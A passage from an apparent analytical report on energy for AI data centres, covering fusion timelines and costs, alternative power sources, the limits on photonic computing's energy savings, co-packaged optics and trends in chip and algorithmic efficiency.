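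So far researchers have bred tritium only in laboratory conditions. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems joins UKAEA's tritium blanket testing programme* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in July 2026 CFS became the first foreign company to join a British programme to test the process. Joining is sensible but late for a company that plans to run a power plant in the early 2030s. According to Troy Carter of Oak Ridge, fusion companies have yet to address tritium breeding seriously and hope that the national laboratories will do it.

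### What the critics expect

Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is "confident" that a pilot plant could produce more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s. He thinks the first plants will then need about ten years of testing, so he expects commercial reactors around the middle of the century. Carter also thinks a pilot plant in the 2030s is feasible. These scientists believe in fusion and have spent their careers on it, but their dates are at least five years later than the companies'.

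Helion faces harsher criticism. The French plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas argued in a 2026 paper that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he admits he is pessimistic about every fusion company. Helion answers that its machine recovers electricity much more efficiently than in older estimates, but its figure of more than 95% is a projection for optimised pulses. Helion has the instruments to measure the energy in Polaris's capacitors before and after a good pulse, which would be far more convincing.

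The fusion industry bases its case for an early date partly on power purchase agreements. Andrew Holland, who heads the Fusion Industry Association, says their existence shows that commercial fusion is "on the horizon". The agreements don't show this, because buyers risk too little by signing them.

SPARC will probably pass Q = 1 before the end of the decade. ARC could deliver power in 2033 if SPARC works soon and the blanket causes no serious trouble, but the late 2030s are more likely. Helion could be first if its physics is right. To reach 50 MW by 2030, it would have to solve the problems of energy balance, pulse rate and component lifetime almost at once, which seems unlikely.

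### What fusion electricity would cost

Fusion fuel costs very little, so the price of fusion power depends mainly on what the plant costs to build and how much of the year it runs. Economists combine these in the levelised cost, the average price per megawatt-hour at which a plant recovers all its costs over its life. Suppose the owner has to pay 10% of the construction cost every year in interest and repayment. Construction alone then adds this much to each megawatt-hour:

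| Construction cost per kW | Plant runs 80% of the year | Plant runs 50% of the year |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | $34 | $55 |
| $5,000 | $71 | $114 |
| $10,000 | $143 | $228 |

The owner also has to pay staff and replace damaged parts.

The lowest figure in the table comes from a study that *Nuclear fusion for AI* (2026) reviews. The study estimated an average of $1.2 billion for plants of about 500 MW, or about $2,400 per kilowatt, assuming that companies had already built many of them. This is very hard to believe. Data centre developers pay $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt for just a turbine adapted from a jet engine, and the newest American fission reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost roughly $15,000 per kilowatt. Most fusion plants would need the same kind of steam turbine as a fission plant, as well as magnets or lasers, a blanket and a tritium factory.

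Estimates of the full levelised cost are higher. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) summarises industry and investor reports, which typically put this cost at $150 to $200 per megawatt-hour for the first commercial plants in the 2030s. The reports describe $60 to $100 as plausible only after companies have built many plants and learned from them.

*Too cheap to meter?* (2026) put the cost studies of recent decades on a common basis and calculated costs for many random combinations of their assumptions. For mature plants, it found mean costs of $115 for magnetic machines such as tokamaks, $110 for laser machines and $144 for the family that includes Helion's. *Nuclear fusion for AI* gives $140 for mature magnetic fusion. The table compares these figures with the ranges that the investment bank Lazard published in 2024 for new, unsubsidised American plants.

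| Source of electricity | Levelised cost per MWh |
|---|---|
| Fusion, first commercial plants | $150–200 |
| Fusion, mature plants | $60–144 |
| Small fission reactors | $95 |
| Large fission reactors | $142–222 |
| Efficient gas plants | $45–108 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | $60–210 |

*Nuclear fusion for AI* concludes that magnetic fusion at $140 is "already cost-competitive". This is too generous, because the $140 is a projection for plants that companies might build after decades of practice, while Lazard's figures are for plants a customer could order in 2024. Even at $140, fusion would cost more than any efficient gas plant in Lazard's range. It would compare better with solar and batteries, because four hours of storage is far too little to run a data centre through the night.

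Helion expects its electricity to be among the cheapest because its plant needs no steam turbine or cooling towers, though it gives no price. The argument has some merit, since the plant's main costs are capacitors and power electronics, which factories can mass-produce. But the saving depends on the electricity recovery that Helion's critics doubt.

#### How fast costs would fall

The cost projections for mature plants assume that costs will fall as more plants are built. The experience rate is the percentage by which costs fall each time the total number of plants doubles. *Too cheap to meter?* calculates that the published projections imply a rate of more than 30%. The rate for solar panels, the most famous example of falling energy costs, was about 20%. The paper urges policymakers to be cautious about developers' claims.

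In *Nuclear energy*, a summary of their research in *Nature Energy*, Tang, Noll and colleagues conclude that magnetic and laser fusion are unlikely to become competitive because their experience rates will be low. Lingxi Tang told the IET, in *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, that there was "a large discrepancy" between the rates others had assumed and a sensible range.

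The disagreement matters enormously. Suppose the first plant sells electricity at $175 and the experience rate applies to the whole price. The number of plants it would take to reach $100 is:

| Experience rate | Plants needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3 |
| 20% | 6 |
| 10% | 40 |
| 5% | 1,900 |

Large fission reactors, perhaps the closest comparison, have often become more expensive over time. Small machines built on a production line usually do better on cost, which favours Helion's plan for 50 MW units. CFS has also become much faster at making magnets. One of its managers told Schatz that a layer of a magnet "used to take months" and now takes a shift. But the company still has to pour concrete and install turbines at every site.

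AI companies can afford to pay for this learning more easily than most customers. On the earlier figures for a 1 GW site, raising the electricity price from $60 to $200 per MWh would increase the total cost of computing by about 11%, so a high price alone wouldn't stop them from buying the output of the first few plants. It would stop most other customers, which means AI companies would have to pay for the next few dozen plants as well.

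### How long 100 GW would take

A single 400 MW plant would supply less than half of one of today's largest AI sites. To supply 100 GW, about twice the present power capacity of the world's AI data centres, companies would need 250 of them. Starting from one plant, that takes about eight doublings:

log₂(250) ≈ 7.97

If the first plant runs in 2033 and the total doubles every two years, the fleet reaches 100 GW after 16 years, in 2049. The date changes a great deal with the assumptions:

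| First plant | Doubling every year | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2038 | 2046 | 2054 |
| 2033 | 2041 | 2049 | 2057 |
| 2038 | 2046 | 2054 | 2062 |

Doubling every two years is already faster than fission grew. The world's fission capacity rose from about 1 GW in 1960 to 100 GW in the late 1970s, doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace fusion would reach 100 GW in about 2054. Doubling every two years would also require investors to commit early. If a plant takes four years to build, companies must have three more under construction when the first one opens, before anyone knows how well it runs. In the last two years before 2049 they would have to finish 125 plants, or 25 GW a year, which is about the capacity of the gas turbines GE Vernova plans to make annually.

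Tritium supply could also slow this down. Suppose a new plant needs 5 kg of tritium to start. An existing plant that bred 5% more tritium than it burned would accumulate that much in about two years. If it bred only 2% more, it would need four and a half years, and longer once we count the tritium that decays in storage.

In the central case, fusion supplies 0.8 GW in 2035 and about 4.5 GW in 2040. That is far too little to affect the growth of AI in the 2030s, when the industry may want tens of gigawatts a year.

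OpenAI and Helion have reportedly discussed 50 GW for 2035, equal to a thousand Orions. If the first plant reached full power at the end of 2030, total capacity would have to double every six months or less for five years. Factories have expanded output of simple products that fast, but no type of power plant has come close. Larger units would reduce the number of doublings, but Helion would have to design them first.

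### Whether AI can shorten the wait

AI companies respond that AI itself will speed up fusion. CFS is working with Google DeepMind on this, and some of the work clearly suits AI.

A tokamak has to adjust its magnets thousands of times a second to keep the plasma in shape. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss researchers trained an AI system to do this on a small tokamak in Lausanne. Better control should mean fewer disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly escapes and can damage the wall. AI can also learn to imitate slow physics simulations, so engineers can compare thousands of designs in the time one used to take. AI systems now prove hard theorems and write most of the leading AI companies' code, and they could take over much of the analysis between experiments.

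AI models of fusion still need data from experiments. No tokamak has yet held a plasma that heats itself mainly through fusion, so an AI system trained on older machines has to extrapolate to SPARC, just as a physicist does. Helion is building Tiny Merge because its last machine raised questions that calculation alone had not settled. Better models would help Helion choose its next experiment, but it would still have to build and run the equipment.

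Other steps depend even less on thinking. Proving that a reactor wall lasts five years under neutron bombardment requires long irradiation tests, although AI could narrow the list of materials to try. Tritium breeding at full scale also has to be proven through long physical tests. Pouring concrete, obtaining transformers and connecting to the grid will take about as long for a fusion plant as for any other power plant.

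Suppose two of the seven years between now and 2033 go to research and design, and five to building and commissioning. If AI made research and design ten times as fast, the first plant would open about 1.8 years earlier, and the fleet would reach 100 GW in 2047 rather than 2049. Faster research brings the 100 GW date forward only by as much as it brings forward the first plant's opening.

The doubling time matters much more, since cutting it from two years to one would save eight years. To do that, AI would have to speed up mining, manufacturing and construction, probably with large numbers of robots. Altman expects machines to take over building data centres, and if that happens in the next decade, the schedule above will be much too slow. But the same robots could build solar farms, batteries and fission reactors, which people already know how to make. Cheap automated construction would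 therefore make power abundant sooner, but fusion might not supply a large share of it.

Money could also help. Marshall reports that investors have put a total of $14.2 billion into fusion companies. Five technology companies together spent that much on capital projects in about 13 days of 2025. AI companies could easily fund several designs at once, so that one bad result would not set back the whole field. They could also pay for neutron and blanket tests now, years before a plant needs the results.

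### Other power sources for the 2030s

Gas will probably supply most new on-site power for the next several years. A few alternatives that don't burn fuel are closer to deployment than fusion because engineers have already run them.

Owners have set out to reopen three closed American fission plants: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa, and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the Three Mile Island reactor's output, and Google has agreed to buy most of Duane Arnold's. A restart takes a few years and avoids most of the construction risk. But the three plants total only about 2.2 GW, and hardly any other closed plants are in good enough condition to restart.

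**Small fission reactors** generate up to about 300 MW each and are meant to be built largely in factories. The physics is well understood and the fuel is available, although some designs need more highly enriched fuel, which is in short supply. World Nuclear News reported in July 2026 that the American company Oklo had received clearance to start up a test reactor. The $95 estimate for small reactors is as unproven as the estimates for fusion, because nobody in the United States has yet built them in series. They are still clearly ahead of fusion, because a small reactor that works as designed will produce net electricity on its first day at full power.

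Conventional geothermal plants need natural underground reservoirs of hot water. Newer companies such as Fervo Energy use methods from the shale gas industry to drill into hot dry rock, crack it and pump water through. Fervo planned to open its first large plant, in Utah, with 100 MW in 2026 and expand it to 500 MW by 2028. Geothermal plants run day and night, and Lazard estimated in 2024 that their power costs $64 to $106 per megawatt-hour. It is uncertain how quickly the rock cools and how much deeper companies must drill outside the American West. If Fervo's costs hold up, this newer kind of geothermal power is the most promising of the new sources for the early 2030s.

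**Data centres in orbit.** A satellite in the right orbit gets sunlight almost all the time and needs no grid connection or local permit. Generating 1 GW would take about 3 km² of solar panels at 25% efficiency. The chips' heat can leave only as radiation, because there is no air or water to carry it away. A flat radiator at 60 °C gives off about 1.25 kW per square metre, counting both sides, so shedding 1 GW of heat would take another 0.8 km² of radiator.

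The cost of orbital computing depends mostly on launch prices. If the satellites weighed 10 kg per kilowatt, a gigawatt of computing would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Launching it would cost $15 billion at $1,500 per kilogram, roughly today's price on a large rocket, compared with about $2 billion for a gigawatt of gas turbines on the ground. At $200 per kilogram, which Google's researchers have suggested launches might reach by the mid-2030s, the same launch would cost $2 billion. The owner would also have to build the satellites, and broken chips would be hard to replace. Orbital computing mainly needs much cheaper launches, but unlike fusion it doesn't depend on an unproven way of making energy, and companies can test it one satellite at a time.

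## How much energy photonics saves in a whole data centre

A photonic processor can save only the energy that chips now spend on matrix arithmetic. Memory, networks, cooling and the rest of the server would still need electricity, so a chip that did this arithmetic with a tenth of the energy would cut a data centre's consumption by much less than nine tenths. Using light to carry data between chips saves less energy in theory, but companies already sell the equipment for it.

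### Where the electricity goes

AI chips use about 41% of the power of a frontier data centre at peak load, according to the Epoch AI estimate given earlier. The rest of each server, including ordinary processors and the links between chips, uses 22%. Switches and management machines outside the servers use 9%, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses account for a little under 29%. These shares are for a peak PUE of 1.4. At a PUE of 1.2, the AI chips' share would be about 48%.

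Inside the chip, moving a number often takes far more energy than multiplying it. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, collect these figures for Nvidia's A100:

| Action | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation in the matrix units | 0.70 |
| One 16-bit operation in the general-purpose units | 12.97 |
| Moving a byte from memory next to the arithmetic units | 12.72 |
| Moving a byte from the chip's shared cache | 37.68 |
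| Moving a byte from high-bandwidth memory | 104.88 |
| Sending a byte to another AI chip | 64 |

Arithmetic's share therefore depends on how often the chip reuses each number it fetches. Training and prefill multiply large matrices, so they reuse each number many times. At the A100's top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, the matrix units would draw 218 W, or 55% of the chip's rated 400 W. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) found that moving data took 17.9% of the energy in a large matrix multiplication on the newer B200. The other 82% includes arithmetic, background power and other instructions, so half is a reasonable estimate for arithmetic alone.

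In text generation, by contrast, a chip writing one token for one user fetches each weight from memory and uses it for a single multiplication and addition. On the A100 figures, fetching a 16-bit weight takes 210 pJ and the arithmetic takes 1.4 pJ, less than 1% of the total. *Exstill* (2026), by the designers of a competing chip, also puts arithmetic at a fraction of a percent of a token's energy on a graphics processor serving a small model.

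The chip still draws a lot of power when its arithmetic units are mostly idle. *AMMA* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured an H100 running attention, the step in which a language model looks back over earlier tokens, for one user with a long text. The chip used 5% of its computing capacity but drew 693 W, almost its full 700 W. The paper attributes 125 W to static power, which the chip draws even when idle, and under 200 W to memory. Most of the remaining 370 W went to the cache, the on-chip network and control circuits. This split comes partly from a model, but the total was measured directly. Faster multiplication would hardly change that total.

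### The limit on savings

The saving for the whole site is:

share of power saved = AI chips' share × arithmetic's share of chip energy × (1 − 1 ÷ improvement)

Suppose AI chips take 40% of the power, matrix arithmetic is half of that, and light cuts the energy for arithmetic tenfold:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 18%

The site could do the same work with 82% of the power, or about 1.22 times as much work with the same power.

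This calculation slightly understates the saving from photonics because it leaves cooling and electrical losses unchanged, even though chips that draw less power also give off less heat. If overhead falls in proportion to IT power, the saving is about 26% and the site can do 1.35 times as much computation per watt. The table shows how much computation a site could do per watt, compared with today.

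| Arithmetic's share of chip energy | Tenfold cut, overhead unchanged | Tenfold cut, overhead falls too | Free arithmetic, overhead falls too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| 80% | 1.40 | 1.70 | 1.85 |

A site that spent half its chip energy on large matrix multiplications and half on generating text would be near the 25% row. Even if the arithmetic used no energy, the site could do only about 17% more computation. In the 50% row, cutting the energy for arithmetic tenfold gives the same gain as seven to eleven months of the recent 40% yearly improvement in electronic chips. A hundredfold cut would save little more, because other parts of the data centre would already be using nearly all the power.

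The energy saving could be larger if replacing several electronic chips with one photonic processor also removed the need for a separate host processor for each chip. But the photonic processor would have to receive data as fast as all those chips combined, and moving that data also takes energy.

The tenfold cut also has to account for the energy used by everything the chip needs to multiply with light. Lightmatter advertises 262 trillion operations per watt in *Building What Comes Next*, about 320 times the efficiency calculated earlier for its complete processor package. It doesn't state which components the higher figure covers. Andrulis (2024), in *Architecture-Level Modeling of Photonic Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, modelled whole photonic systems and found that converters and main memory can use a significant part of the energy.

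### Precision

Light arrives as separate photons, at random moments. A detector that receives 10,000 photons on average typically counts about 100 too many or too few, because the error grows with the square root of the number of photons. Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of brightness levels the detector has to distinguish, so the error must halve relative to the signal. That takes four times as many photons, so going from 4-bit to 8-bit results multiplies the optical energy by 4⁴, or 256. When noise in the detector's own circuits dominates, each extra bit needs only about twice as much light.

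Designers can overcome photon noise with less light per multiplication by using longer sums. *Optical Transformers* (2023) explains that precision depends on the total number of photons that reach the detector for the whole sum, so doubling the number of products halves the light each one needs. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) describes an optical machine that needed less than one photon per multiplication when it added up long lists.

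An 8-bit result needs about 65,000 photons, which carry roughly 8 femtojoules at the infrared wavelengths these chips use. If the result is a sum of 4,096 products, the light energy per product is hundreds of thousands of times less than the 1.4 picojoules an A100 uses for each multiplication and addition. Inefficient lasers and lost light would remove much of this advantage, but it would still be large.

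Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) simulated three types of photonic processor in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*. Converters and modulators used more energy than the lasers or data movement, a result they call a "precision wall". They assume that the energy per conversion doubles with each bit, so 8-bit converters use 16 times as much as 4-bit ones.

Photonic computers can work with less finely graded brightness if they use fewer bits, which many AI models tolerate. They can also represent a number by how many pulses in a stream are switched on, so that the detector only has to tell light from dark. However, an 8-bit number can take up to 256 pulses, so greater precision makes the machine slower. *Green Light* (2026) compares three photonic designs with this kind of signal and with ordinary analogue brightness.

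### Loading the weights

The earlier formula for converter energy, 2E ÷ N, assumed that the weights were already in the array. Loading an N × N array takes another N² conversions. If the array uses each set of weights for R inputs before loading the next set, then:

converter energy per multiplication = 2E ÷ N + E ÷ R

With N = 128, loading the weights uses more energy than converting the inputs and outputs unless each set of weights is used for more than 64 input vectors. A bigger array reduces the input and output energy per multiplication, but not the loading energy. If the array used its weights only once and each conversion took 1 pJ, conversion alone would take just over 1 pJ per multiplication. That is not much less than the A100's 1.4 pJ, and it excludes the energy used by the lasers.

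Photonic chips have to reload weights often to run language models, because the models are so large. Lightmatter's four cores hold 65,536 weights between them, so a model with 7 billion parameters would have to fill the cores about 107,000 times to process one batch of inputs. *ENLighten* (2025) lists this mismatch between small photonic arrays and large models as one of two main obstacles, along with the energy used by conversion and data movement.

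Changing the weights can also be slow. In an interferometer mesh, a computer must first calculate the setting of every interferometer, which Zhu and colleagues say takes about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12 × 12 matrix on an ordinary processor. Many of the parts that apply the settings then take between 10 nanoseconds and 10 microseconds to change. An array running at 5 gigahertz would miss 50,000 steps during a 10-microsecond change.

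Lightmatter avoids slow optical tuning by setting the weights electronically at the detectors. Other researchers store each weight as charge on a capacitor beside its modulator. One converter can then charge many capacitors in turn, which cuts the number of weight converters from N² to N. This simplifies the hardware and reduces the power that idle converters waste, though each new weight still needs a conversion.

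Developers can also shrink the model. ENLighten's compression method halved the size of an image model with a loss of about 1% in accuracy. On ENLighten's proposed processor, the compressed model's energy-delay product (energy multiplied by running time) was 2.5 times better than that of the best earlier photonic design. This doesn't show that photonic chips beat electronic ones, which can also run compressed models.

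### Memory during text generation

Fast loading doesn't help if the weights arrive slowly from memory. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) calculates that fetching the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.24 joules per token with low-power memory, no matter how little energy the arithmetic uses.

Operators can spread the energy used to fetch weights across many users by generating text for them at once, because each weight fetched then serves all of them. On the A100 figures, arithmetic would use as much energy as fetching weights if a chip handled 150 requests together. Yu and colleagues put batches at 1 to 32 requests for services that need fast answers about long texts. With 32 requests, arithmetic would use about 18% of the combined energy for arithmetic and fetching weights.

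Each request also has its own stored context, a record of earlier tokens that the chip rereads to generate each new token. Users can't share these reads unless their texts overlap, so the energy used for rereading grows with the number of users and the length of their texts. Photonic arithmetic is therefore particularly ill-suited to long conversations and AI agents.

*LightCode* (2025) gives a more optimistic estimate of the energy savings. It simulated two small language models on a mix of electronic and photonic hardware and found that they used much less energy but ran no faster, because memory was the bottleneck. The savings depend on the photonic parts using as little energy as the simulation assumed, which nobody has yet achieved in a complete machine of this kind.

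Designers' best option is to use optical hardware for the tasks that suit it. Lumai aims its optical server at prefill, which can use each weight for hundreds or thousands of tokens. Electronic chips with fast memory could then generate the answer. This division of work is sensible, but it limits the saving to prefill's share of a data centre's electricity.

### Attention and non-linear steps

Most photonic processors leave the non-linear steps to electronics, where these steps use little energy today. On the A100 figures, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs uses about 23 microjoules for the matrix multiplication and about 0.5 for the non-linear step, assuming that step needs ten general-purpose operations per output. If light cut the energy for the matrix multiplication tenfold, the non-linear step would use almost a fifth of the new total. MIT's small chip avoids some of this energy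 use by doing the non-linear step with light.

Attention is harder because it multiplies two matrices that the model has just calculated. The processor can't prepare either of them in advance, which rules out interferometer meshes that take milliseconds to set up. Both matrices can also contain negative numbers, so processors that represent numbers by brightness have to split each matrix into a positive and a negative part and do four multiplications instead of one. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this raises hardware complexity and energy use by a factor of two to four.

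One design, the Lightening-Transformer, uses fast modulators for both matrices and shares each converted number among several calculations. Zhu and colleagues simulated it running attention and found it more energy-efficient than Nvidia's B200, even with converters, lasers and memory included. This is the best evidence that photonics could handle attention efficiently. But a working chip would be much more convincing, because Zhu also helped design the Lightening-Transformer and such simulators only approximate the effects of temperature changes and manufacturing errors.

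### Size and temperature

Optical parts can't shrink like transistors because they must be at least roughly as large as the wavelength of the light, and most are much larger. Each of Lightmatter's 128 × 128 cores measures 14 by 25 mm, according to Dumé. With its control circuits, each weight takes up about 0.02 mm², a square about 146 micrometres across. A 512 × 512 core at the same density would cover about 5,600 mm². Standard lithography can print a chip of only about 858 mm² in one piece, so Lightmatter would have to pack the parts more than six times as tightly to make the 512 × 512 core it says is possible.

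Larger arrays also lose more light. Every 3 decibels of extra loss doubles the laser power needed. *Green Light* shows that loss and interference between colours eventually leave too little light for the detectors.

Silicon rings are more sensitive to temperature than some other components. The wavelength each ring traps shifts by about 0.08 nanometres per degree Celsius, and many rings respond to a band only 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres wide, so a change of a few degrees can ruin the calculation. Designers add heaters and control circuits to hold each ring steady, and these use power even when the chip is idle.

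Designers can make up for the size of the parts by running each one with several colours of light at once and a faster clock. They can also use computers to find unusually shaped parts that do the same job in far less space. Some of the smallest designs use fixed patterns that bend light without any power, but the manufacturer sets their weights permanently, so a data centre that has to change models can't use them.

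Photonics may have an advantage in speed before it has one in energy. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) proposes photonic systems but says that digital chips use the least energy per operation and that the main strength of photonics is how many operations it can do at once.

### Training compared with inference

Training is in one way the better target, because it keeps the matrix units busy and uses each weight for many tokens, so arithmetic takes a large share of the energy. But small errors matter more in training, because it adds up millions of tiny corrections to the weights, and analogue noise can swamp a correction much smaller than the weight itself. The processor also has to run the network backwards to calculate the corrections, and store intermediate results in memory until it needs them. Zhu and colleagues warn that some materials that store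 weights without power may wear out when rewritten so often.

Nearly all the published demonstrations are of inference. Besides the programs described earlier, Lightmatter lists text generation with NanoGPT, a very small language model, on Shakespeare's writing. The MIT group did train its six-channel network on the chip, which shows that training with light is possible, but a frontier model has many billions of times as many weights. Mixed systems, in which light does some of the multiplication and digital chips keep exact copies of the weights, seem the most plausible route to training with light, but nobody has shown that one saves energy when training a large language model.

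### Moving data with light

Data centres already use light to carry data between racks. Usually, a switch chip sends an electrical signal 15 to 30 cm across a circuit board to a plug-in module on the front panel. The signal weakens and blurs on the way, so a small processor in the module cleans it up before a modulator turns it into light.

Co-packaged optics moves the conversion into the same package as the switch chip. This shortens the electrical path to millimetres or less and removes the need for the clean-up processor. Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, says in *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* that signal loss falls from about 20 decibels to 4, so about 40% of the signal's power gets through instead of 1%. It also says the lasers stay in removable modules so that technicians can replace them.

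In *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) compare the power use of the two arrangements. They use their own estimates for Nvidia's switch and Meta's figures for Broadcom's. The last column is calculated from the one before it.

| Connection | Power per 800 gigabits a second (W) | Energy per bit (pJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in module, SemiAnalysis | 16–17 | 20–21 |
| Co-packaged, Nvidia | 4–5 | 5–6 |
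| Plug-in module, Meta | 15 | 19 |
| Co-packaged, Broadcom | 5.4 | 7 |

The advantage of co-packaged optics looks smaller against plug-in modules without the clean-up processor. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) also counts the electrical circuits in the sending chip. It estimates 13 pJ per bit for these modules, 12 for co-packaged optics, and 4.3 for Lightmatter's Passage, which puts the optics directly beneath the chip. Much of the saving from co-packaging therefore comes from removing the inefficient clean-up processor, and data centres could get part of that saving from simpler plug-in modules.

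#### The saving for a whole cluster

Patel and colleagues describe a cluster of 200,000 GB300 chips that needs 435 MW of IT power. Its plug-in optical modules draw 17 MW, or about 4% of that. Co-packaged optics would remove 84% of the module power in such a network, but the switches would draw 23% more because they would contain the optics. The network as a whole would use 23% less power. It accounts for only 9% of the cluster's power, so the cluster would save about 2%. The new switches have more ports, which can let an operator remove one of the network's three layers and raise the cluster's saving to about 4%.

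Lambda's estimate is similar once it includes the whole server. The company calculates that 216 co-packaged switches would free 658 kW in a cluster of 10,368 AI chips, enough to run 470 more. But Lambda counts only the 1,400 W that each chip itself draws. At the 2.12 kW per chip used earlier, which includes the rest of the server, the freed power would run about 310 more chips, an increase of 3%.

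At a site with 1 GW of IT power, saving 2% to 4% would free enough power to run about 9,400 to 19,000 more GB300 chips. This would help when power is scarce, but it would not change how many power plants the industry needs.

#### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia announced its first co-packaged switches in March 2025. In January 2026 Patel and colleagues still expected slow adoption, because the savings were modest and buyers worried about repairs and depending on one supplier. By July, Nvidia and Broadcom were moving to volume production, though manufacturing yields and packaging capacity might limit it, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*.

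On 14 August Nvidia announced full production of its Spectrum-X photonic switches and claimed a fivefold cut in power, according to *英伟达官宣CPO交换机全面量产！硅光新时代来了？* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. If the SemiAnalysis figures are right, that claim can't apply to the whole network, because even removing a network layer saves less than half of the network's power. The claimed cut is closer to the saving in the optical parts alone.

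The first large deployment followed in November, when Lambda connected more than 10,000 AI chips in Quebec. In *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*, Rojas (2026) reports that the optics ran at a median of 36 °C, compared with 51 °C for plug-in modules. In Lambda's benchmarks, messages took 3.8% less time to arrive within a rack and 10.1% less across a larger group of racks. Throughput was the same, so these tests don't show that the chips did more work. Nvidia says the switches are up to 15 times as reliable. If that is true in practice, large training runs will stop less often, which could be worth more than the direct power saving.

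#### Optical links between AI chips

The faster links that let a group of AI chips work almost as one machine still use copper. A Blackwell chip such as the GB300 sends 7.2 trillion bits a second over these links, nine times as much as over the main network. Copper carries data this fast for only about two metres, so the group has to fit into one or two racks. Patel and colleagues expect optics to matter most in these links, because it would let companies build much larger groups.

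Replacing the copper would save little energy directly. When a Blackwell chip sends data at full speed, its links would use 58 W if they needed 8 pJ per bit, the figure Karfakis and colleagues give for the A100. At the 4.3 pJ per bit estimated for Passage, they would use 31 W. The difference is about 2% of the GB300's 1,400 W.

Better links could save more by reducing the static power that chips waste while they wait for the network, a loss that *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) describes. If faster links raised utilisation from 40% to 44%, a site would do 10% more computation with the same chips. Busier chips would draw somewhat more power, so computation per watt would rise by less than 10%. The gain would vary with the model and with how well its developers had already hidden the delays.

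Lightmatter plans to introduce these links before photonic computing. Its roadmap schedules optics near the processor for 2026, co-packaged optics for 2027, optics beneath the chips from 2028 and a complete photonic computing system for 2030 or later.

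## Whether efficiency gains reduce the demand for power

By the time photonic processors are ready for data centres, the electronic chips they are meant to replace will have improved, and AI software will need fewer calculations for the same result. Both trends are fast enough that AI's electricity use would fall sharply if people kept asking AI to do the same things, but consumption has kept growing.

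### Better chips

Leading AI chips double their performance per watt every two years, a gain of about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI puts the gain at 26% a year for a broader set of chips used in machine learning. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives 30% to 40% a year for leading chips and says progress is gradually slowing as transistors get harder to shrink.

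Using lower-precision numbers also raises efficiency. On the chip figures given earlier, the GB300 does only 1.27 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100 of 2022, but it does six times as many operations per joule at 4 bits as at 16. Chipmakers can't repeat such cuts in precision many times, because a number needs at least one bit and most models lose accuracy well before that.

S&P Global (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that its Vera Rubin platform will deliver ten times the performance per watt of Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB300. It also reports that each Rubin chip draws up to 2.3 kW, roughly double the power of its predecessor. A tenfold gain in efficiency probably comes from software, memory and networking as well as from the chip itself.

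Even if their efficiency improved by only 40% a year, electronic chips would do 3.8 times as much work per joule in 2030 as in 2026. A photonic processor ten times as efficient as the electronic chips of 2026 would therefore be only 2.6 times as efficient as its electronic rivals if it went on sale in 2030, and would have no advantage by 2033.

### Better software

Developers also need less computation each year to reach a given result in pre-training, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates. Epoch AI found that the computation required halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. A study of open models put the fall at about threefold, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold.

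Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, gives an even higher estimate.

The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely publish how much computation they used, so each trend is based on a handful of models. The estimates also measure different things. The sixtyfold figure tracks the least computation that any model has needed to reach a given level of ability. A later model can reach that level with less computation by learning from the answers of an earlier, larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the computation, but that 3% excludes the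 computation used to train the teacher. Threefold is therefore a reasonable, cautious figure for pre-training, and the much higher ones describe how quickly later models can match earlier ones.

Some of these savings also appear in full only in large training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer with the older type of network it replaced. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers have to use more computation to get the full benefit of such a design, so it is unlikely to lower their electricity use.

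The 40% gain in chips and a threefold gain in software multiply to about 4.2, so pre-training a model of fixed ability takes roughly a quarter of the energy it took a year earlier. But developers keep training more capable models, and the computation in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The power these runs draw has historically grown 2.2-fold a year.

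### How far chips can go

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum heat = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

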